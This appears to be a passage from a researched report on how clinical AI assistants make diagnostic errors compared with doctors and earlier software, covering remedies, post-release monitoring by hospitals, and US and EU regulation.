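Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. This would be useful for assistants that interrupt the doctor, such as AI Consult in Kenya. Clinicians there ignored a lot of good advice, but without a baseline, no one can tell whether they had grown tired of the alerts or had never trusted them.

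### Where doctors' diagnoses go wrong

In the most influential study of why doctors make diagnostic errors, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) analysed 100 cases in internal medicine and sorted doctors' thinking errors into three groups. In the worked case, a doctor who doesn't know that surgery raises the risk of clots has faulty knowledge. One who never examines the leg has gathered the data badly. One who sees the swollen calf and still settles on a COPD flare-up has made an error of synthesis, putting the findings together wrongly.

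Among doctors' own errors, errors of synthesis were by far the most common, and faulty knowledge was uncommon. The most common single problem was premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early. When an AI assistant presents a secondary diagnosis as the main one, the result can look exactly like premature closure.

Sarvari and Al-fagih write that 75% of diagnostic errors are cognitive, which is close to Graber and colleagues' result but oversimplifies it. Graber and colleagues found that thinking errors contributed to 74% of cases but were the only cause in 28%. Another 46% involved both thinking errors and organisational failures, such as poor communication. The cases came from sources such as autopsies and voluntary reports, so the percentages may not hold for diagnostic errors in general.

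Another classification, DEER (Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research), records where in the diagnostic process the error happened. Its stages run from access to care, through the history, examination, tests and assessment, to referral and follow-up. In 2009 Schiff and colleagues applied it to 583 errors doctors had reported. The testing stage accounted for 44%, assessment for 32%, and the history and the examination for about 10% each. Pulmonary embolism was one of the two diagnoses doctors most often reported missing or delaying.

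The two studies seem to disagree about whether thinking or testing is the main problem because they answer different questions. Suppose a doctor settles on a COPD flare-up and therefore never orders the CT scan. DEER could classify this as a testing error because the scan is missing, while Graber and colleagues would classify it as premature closure, the reason the scan wasn't ordered. When a tester finds the scan missing from an AI assistant's plan, the error can likewise be classified by the missing test or by the reasoning that led to it.

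### How much harm diagnostic errors do

The most widely quoted estimate, published by Newman-Toker and colleagues in 2023, is that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States, with a plausible range of 598,000 to just over a million. The estimate includes about 371,000 deaths, roughly one in eight of all US deaths.

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated the number of these patients rather than counting them. They multiplied the number of people who get each of several major diseases by published rates of misdiagnosis and of serious harm after misdiagnosis, then scaled the total up to cover other diseases. Small errors in these rates can change the result by hundreds of thousands of people.

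Reviews of patients' records give lower figures. In 2024 Auerbach and colleagues examined the records of 2,428 US hospital patients who had died or been moved to intensive care. They found diagnostic errors in 23% of the patients, but judged that errors had contributed to only 6.6% of the deaths. This doesn't disprove the larger estimate, because the study covered only hospital patients and would have missed, for example, someone who was sent home with an undiagnosed embolism and died there.

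Researchers also disagree about what counts as a death caused by error. In 2001 Hayward and Hofer asked doctors to review all aspects of care in 111 hospital deaths. The reviewers rated 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable, but estimated that with the best care only 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good mental condition. An error in the care of a dying patient may shorten life by only a few days.

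Such numbers also change as people repeat them. In their introduction, Sarvari and Al-fagih attribute about 10% of patient deaths to diagnostic errors, but in their abstract they write that 1 in 10 patients die of such errors, which would be far more deaths. Even the lowest estimates leave plenty of room for an assistant to help, but none can establish that an assistant would prevent these deaths, because it might miss the same patients as doctors do.

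### What is old and what is new

All three failures have close relatives among the errors of doctors and earlier software:

| Assistant's failure | Closest error by a doctor | Closest error in earlier software |
|---|---|---|
| Missed essential finding | Faulty data gathering, or failing to see that a finding matters | The amiodarone alert that didn't recognise the new drug code |
| Promoted secondary diagnosis | Premature closure, or giving a competing diagnosis too much weight | A symptom checker that lists the correct diagnosis too low |
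| Unsupported inference | Writing "no previous clots" without having asked | The aspirin alert that treated a failed lookup as "not taking the drug" |

The errors are similar, but the practical problems they cause differ:

| | Doctor | Rule or alert | Sepsis model | Clinical assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | Gathering or weighing the findings | A code, a condition or a data feed | The fit between the score and local patients | Any step from finding the facts to writing the plan |
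| How visible it is | Often only when the patient gets worse | False alarms are obvious, missing alerts are not | False alarms are obvious, missed cases are not | Fluent prose can hide both omissions and false statements |
| Does it repeat identically? | No | Yes, whenever the same conditions apply | Yes, with the same data, version and threshold | Not reliably, because wording and model updates can change the answer |
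| How many patients one fault reaches | One doctor's patients | Everyone the rule covers | Patients at hundreds of hospitals | Anyone whose case triggers it, wherever people use the model |
| Who can catch it | A colleague, a later doctor or the patient | Staff who monitor the number of alerts | A hospital that checks scores against its own cases | A user who reads the record, or a tester who runs many cases |

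The clearest difference from earlier software is that an AI assistant's errors can read like a careful doctor's notes. A mammogram reminder for a baby boy is so absurd that anyone would report it. But if an assistant writes "No history of blood clots", a reader has no reason to question it, even if nobody asked the patient. Doctors also write convincing notes that contain mistakes, but a colleague can ask them whether they asked the patient. An assistant may answer that question with another plausible sentence that is equally unfounded.

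Assistants are also harder to test than rules. A single test patient with the right drug code would have exposed the amiodarone fault, and staff fixed it the day after the researchers found it. If an assistant omits the swollen calf in 5% of its answers, a tester who runs the case 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing the error. Even if the tester does see it, there is no single line of code to correct.

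A hospital should also test the different ways its doctors ask questions, because running the same prompt repeatedly isn't enough. In their 2025 test of 21 models that are no longer current, Sarvari and Al-fagih tried three prompts and two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The share of diagnoses found varied significantly with the prompt but generally changed little with the temperature, though a stable average can hide changes in individual answers.

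Earlier tools such as the sepsis model also had shared faults, but assistants extend them to nearly every kind of diagnosis. They can also weaken second opinions. If two doctors each overlook the calf in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it in only 1%. If both rely on the same assistant-written summary, the figure could be close to 10%. The second doctor may be at another hospital and not realize that both opinions rely on that summary.

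Once developers find a shared fault in an assistant, they can release a correction to every user at once, which is faster than changing the habits of thousands of doctors. But the same update could introduce a new fault just as widely, as the Brigham's software upgrade did.

### Do models fail for the same reasons as doctors?

Researchers often name models' errors after human biases, as Rao and colleagues did with premature closure and Kenaston and colleagues did with GPT-4's errors on cancer notes. The names help describe what went wrong, but they would be much more useful if they also identified the cause, because hospitals could then use remedies that work for doctors.

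Bias labels such as "premature closure" are poor evidence of what caused an error, even when the error is a doctor's. In a 2017 study by Zwaan and colleagues, 37 physicians read eight cases and identified the biases they saw in another doctor's reasoning. They reported about twice as many when the case's ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present was close to chance, with kappas below 0.05. Applying the same labels to a model's errors therefore can't establish that it failed in the same way as a doctor.

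Labels based on a model's written reasoning can also be wrong when the test question is faulty. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) examined the 63 questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong on a medical exam benchmark in early 2025. Of these, 26 were faulty, usually because a picture was missing or the wording was ambiguous. A reviewer who trusted the answer key could have labeled a reasonable answer as biased.

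Liu and colleagues sorted the other 37 into errors of information synthesis, treatment decisions, diagnostic reasoning and basic principles. The first category resembles Graber and colleagues' faulty synthesis, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's written reasons may not be the real ones. They also strengthened internal features associated with reasoning in a small open model, which raised its accuracy on the exam from 56.8% to 59.7%. Changing something inside a model gives better evidence about causes than reading explanations does, but a general gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the model's synthesis errors arise the same way a doctor's do.

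People who hear a long list tend to remember the beginning and end better than the middle, and language models show a similar effect, known as "lost in the middle," with long inputs. But a doctor who misses a nurse's note in the middle of a long record may have forgotten it, while a model that misses the note still has every word of it in its input. Rereading the record would help the doctor, whereas moving the note to the start of the input might help the model.

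Direct tests of early fixation in models have given mixed results. The hints in Afolabi and colleagues' experiment very strongly biased models towards a wrong answer, much as a colleague's suggestion might influence a doctor. But Adewuyi and colleagues' counts for GPT-4o showed no sign of fixation, and most of the models in Mehandru and colleagues' study did better when evidence arrived in stages, whereas a model that fixed on its first idea should have done worse. Many of the lists in Zeng and colleagues' study were too long, which is the opposite of ending the search too early.

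A fairer test would change a suspected cause of error and see whether doctors and models respond alike. Sarvari and Al-fagih link doctors' thinking errors to overload and stress, so a tester could give doctors more time with the worked case and the assistant more computation for reasoning. If only the doctors then found the clot more often, lack of time would explain their error but not the assistant's. Mehandru and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect this result, since GPT-5.2 did about as well there without extra reasoning time.

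## Reducing the errors and catching those that remain after release

Remedies that help doctors may not help assistants, so developers have to test each one on the assistant. The remedy also has to suit the failure. A search of medical guidelines could give an assistant the fact that recent surgery raises the risk of a clot, but it wouldn't show that a particular patient has a swollen calf.

| Remedy | What it could fix in the worked case | What it can't fix | Main cost |
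|---|---|---|---|
| Search of medical sources | Not knowing when a suspected embolism needs a scan | A calf finding that never reached the model | Extra processing for each answer |
| Prompt asking for a complete answer | Leaving out the calf or the scan for brevity | A calf finding that never reached the model | Almost nothing, but some tools get worse |
| Required fields | Leaving out embolism, or turning "not recorded" into "no history of blood clots" | A COPD flare-up ranked above the embolism | A longer answer |
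| Links from claims to the record | An unsupported "no history of blood clots" | A missing calf finding | The doctor's time |
| Review by a second model | Any of the three failures, if the reviewer recognises it | A mistake that both models make | At least one more model run, plus false alarms |

### Medical searches and completeness prompts

Some clinical assistants search medical articles and guidelines before they answer. Wu and colleagues included four of these in their NOHARM tests of May and June 2026. The four had the lowest rates of potentially severe errors, with no significant differences among them. As a group, they also outscored the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best general model with downloadable weights. Their scores fell less than the general models' on altered versions of the cases.

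The search may not account for all of the specialised tools' advantage. Each product also has its developer's own instructions and may use a different underlying model, so the only way to isolate the search's effect is to rerun the same cases with it switched off. However, Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper by Vishwanath and colleagues whose title reports that general-purpose models outperform specialised tools on medical benchmarks.

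A product may also do worse when a doctor types into it than in an automated test. When Wu and colleagues entered the 100 original cases into clinical products by hand, every product they could test both ways scored lower than it had through its automated connection. The manual tests ran slightly earlier, so later updates may explain some of the gap. A hospital should still test the version its doctors will use.

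Wu and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a complete answer, in either 200 or 500 words. It improved the general models' scores but lowered the clinical tools' scores, probably because the developers of those tools had already tuned their instructions. The clinical tools still scored higher. The prompt is nearly free, but a hospital that adds it to a clinical tool without testing could make the advice less safe. Asgari and colleagues' changes to their note-writing prompts had equally unpredictable effects.

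### Required fields and links to the record

A developer can make the assistant fill in a form before it gives a diagnosis. For the worked case, the form might read "recent operations: hip replacement, three weeks ago", "legs: one calf swollen and tender" and "earlier clots: not recorded". For each must-not-miss diagnosis, the assistant would have to enter either the finding that rules it out or the test that could.

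The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives developers similar guidance in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It recommends that the output tell the doctor about missing, corrupted or unexpected data, as the "not recorded" entry does. It also warns against overloading the doctor with information, which is a good reason to keep the form short.

The evidence for required fields is mostly indirect. When Li, Deslandes and colleagues named the most important fields in their prompt for ultrasound reports, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. A form with required fields can also cause errors. A model that has to fill in "earlier clots" may write "none" when the record doesn't mention any, so the form has to accept "not recorded". The model may also leave out whatever isn't on the form, as it did with the fact lists in Asgari and colleagues'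 experiments.

Roberts and colleagues describe linking each claim to its source as the generally accepted remedy for invented statements, but they acknowledge that users seldom follow the links. Software can do some of the checking by marking every claim that has no link. It would mark "No history of blood clots", for example, because the record has no passage to link to. The check would miss a link to a real but irrelevant passage. This matters because the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were much more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a source supported the wrong one.

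### Review by a second model

Wu and colleagues tried three ways of combining leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model could revise its own answer, a different model could revise it, or a final model could merge several independent answers. The gains from adding models depended on the last model being strong, and a badly chosen combination could make the advice worse.

The same final model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when it reviewed another model's answer than when it reviewed its own, with the same number of models in both cases. Teams of models from different companies also did better than one company's models reviewing themselves, which suggests that different companies' models make only some of the same mistakes. A review roughly doubles the cost of an answer, because the second model has to read both the case and the first model's advice. But a hospital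 that already pays for self-review could switch to review by another company's model for about the same price.

A reviewer that only flags errors needs to tell a flawed text from a sound one, and many models do this badly. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models with downloadable weights, including Qwen 3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B. They used pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese that differed by one sentence, which was correct in only one of the two notes. Each model received one note at a time and had to decide whether it contained an error.

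Thirteen of the 15 models got both notes right in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each note. Qwen 3-32B did best, at 28.0%, and Gemma 3-4B did worst, at 4.6%. But on the largest test set, when a model flagged both notes in a pair as containing errors, it had cited the incorrect sentence in the flawed note about 70% of the time. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can locate the relevant text but can't judge it.

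"Worse than a coin" understates the models' ability. The two notes are nearly identical, so a model will often give both the same verdict, and such a pair can never count as correct. Qwen 3-32B flagged 69.4% of flawed notes and 48.6% of sound ones. The difference, about 21 percentage points, should roughly equal the share of pairs it got right minus the share it got backwards. It got 28% right, so it got only about 7% backwards. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was therefore right about four times in five, compared with half the time for a coin. Gemma 3-4B flagged more than 90% of both kinds of note, so it could barely tell them apart.

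Zhang and Beheshti accept that the finding about evidence could also have an explanation less favorable to the models. A sentence that names the diagnosis or the drug is an obvious one to cite, so a model may pick it without having detected anything wrong.

Even Qwen 3-32B would make a poor reviewer by itself. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error. At its rates, the model would catch 35 of them but also flag about 460 sound answers. Only one flag in 14 would be right, and doctors would soon stop reading the flags.

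Stronger models will probably do better. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, got 42.3% of pairs right on the largest test set, compared with 24.3% for the best of the other 15 models. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the final reviewer has to be strong. Their reviewers could also help more easily, because a model that revises a plan can add a missing scan without first deciding whether the plan is wrong.

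The notes contained wrong statements but no omissions, so the study doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice a missing calf finding. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that it often wouldn't unless it had a list of facts to look for. A hospital can test this by giving the reviewer pairs of answers to the hospital's own cases, identical except that one leaves out an essential finding. The hospital should choose a reviewer by how many pairs it gets right, because the usual F1 score can be misleading. A model that flags every answer gets no pairs right, but its 100% recall and 50% precision give it an F1 score of 67%. On Zhang and Beheshti's largest test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores got the fewest pairs right.

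### Monitoring after release

Complaints are a poor guide to how often an assistant omits findings, because doctors can only report the omissions they notice. If an assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and 1% of them leave out an essential finding, doctors might report five of those 100 omissions.

The hospital should therefore take a random sample of answers that nobody complained about. Before opening each answer, a clinician reads the patient's record as it stood when the assistant answered and lists the essential findings and must-not-miss diagnoses. If 3 of 300 answers have a severe omission, the best estimate of the rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 20 and 290 answers a month. Reviewing 300 answers at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours of clinicians' time.

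Very long records would take much longer. Roberts and colleagues describe a shortcut called pooling, which is used to test search engines. The tester runs several search systems on the same record, collects the top results from each, and has people judge only those passages. If every system misses a fact, the people judging never see it, so the assistant's recall will look better than it is. Roberts and colleagues think it would be infeasible for every hospital to do this at full scale each time it adopts a tool. They recommend combining human and automated checking, because a model reliable enough to find every omission could have been used to write the answer.

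The hospital should also work backwards from later diagnoses. Each month it could list the patients with a newly diagnosed pulmonary embolism and look up what the assistant advised in the 30 days before the diagnosis. This finds far more missed embolisms per hour of work than a random sample does, because embolisms are uncommon. But some of the clots will have been impossible to suspect at the time. The reviewers should see only the earlier record, mixed with records of patients who had no clot, so that they can't judge the assistant's advice by the outcome. Patients who went to another hospital, or whose clot nobody found, won't appear on the list.

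After every model update, the hospital should rerun a fixed, private set of cases, with several wordings of each. Twenty runs can easily miss an omission that affects 5% of answers, but 60 runs have only about a 5% chance of missing it. The hospital should also rerun the set on a schedule, because the supplier may change the underlying model without announcing it.

The threshold for withdrawing the assistant has to be in writing before anyone sees the results. Suppose the hospital will tolerate severe omissions in 1% of answers and decides to withdraw the assistant if a sample of 300 answers contains seven or more. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of withdrawing it by mistake is about 3%. If the true rate has risen to 3%, the chance of withdrawing it is about 80%. With monthly samples, a 3% risk adds up to about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken withdrawal a year, and doctors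 would lose good advice each time. The hospital could therefore go back to the previous version while it checks a larger sample, and withdraw the assistant completely only if that sample confirms the problem.

### What US and EU rules require

No US or EU rule specifically requires anyone to test a clinical assistant for missed essential findings, promoted secondary diagnoses or unsupported inferences.

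In the United States, much depends on whether the assistant is legally a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance of January 29, 2026, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from the kind of medical information that professionals discuss with one another or with patients. It must support the professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

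One of the guidance's examples, which closely resembles a clinical assistant, is software that gives a doctor a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software even if it names only one diagnosis, provided that the alternatives are highly improbable and the doctor reviews the result. This leniency depends on judging correctly that the alternatives are improbable, and in the worked case an assistant that answers only "COPD flare-up" has misjudged that.

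The guidance is stricter about emergencies. Software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias, in which it explicitly includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. A product sold to detect embolisms in emergency departments would therefore be a device. A general assistant might not be, even if an emergency doctor asks it about a patient who may have one, because the criteria concern intended use. Software that advises patients meets the definition of a device, but other FDA policies exempt some low-risk software from enforcement.

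To satisfy the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies, identify the data the software needs and show when data are missing. This could reduce missed findings and claims like "no history of blood clots", but the guidance has no comparable advice on checking whether the software ranks the core diagnosis first. The recommendations are not binding, so developers can choose another approach. Few of these products have gone through device review. In autumn 2026, no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

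FDA is considering closer oversight, and in August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the paper's ideas. Before release, developers might have to pass standard tests and then confirm the results with real patient data or a "shadow deployment", in which the software runs without affecting care. After release, they might repeat the tests, have clinicians review samples of answers and watch for declining performance. The law firm Katten points out that the monitoring may also have to cover the underlying model, which another company may control.

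Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how developers should define what a generative AI device has to do, although any pass mark depends on that definition. This matters a great deal for omissions, because an assistant that never mentions the calf could pass if the specification asks only for accurate statements. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

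The EU has stricter rules but has postponed them. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law that delays these requirements took effect on July 27, 2026. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Medical devices mostly belong to the later group, at least in the European Parliament's March 2026 version, as summarised in IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*.

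Some of the requirements may never apply to medical devices. The European Commission can now limit them where product law already contains similar rules for AI, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Meanwhile, an assistant that counts as a medical device must meet the EU's existing device law, which requires clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale but largely lets the manufacturer choose the tests.

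### Incident reports and responsibility

Device manufacturers in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. This duty does not cover an assistant that falls outside the device rules, so a lack of official reports about it is no evidence that it is safe. The doctor may never learn that an assistant left out the calf finding, even if the patient then dies of an embolism.

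Doctors and developers also disagree about who should answer for such a death. According to Wu and colleagues, developers expect doctors to check every answer and take responsibility for it. Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The providers have the better argument on omissions, because doctors can rarely catch them, while a developer can measure how often they happen across thousands of test cases. But developers usually can't see what happened to the patients afterward, so hospitals would still have to compare the tools' answers with later diagnoses and share what they find.
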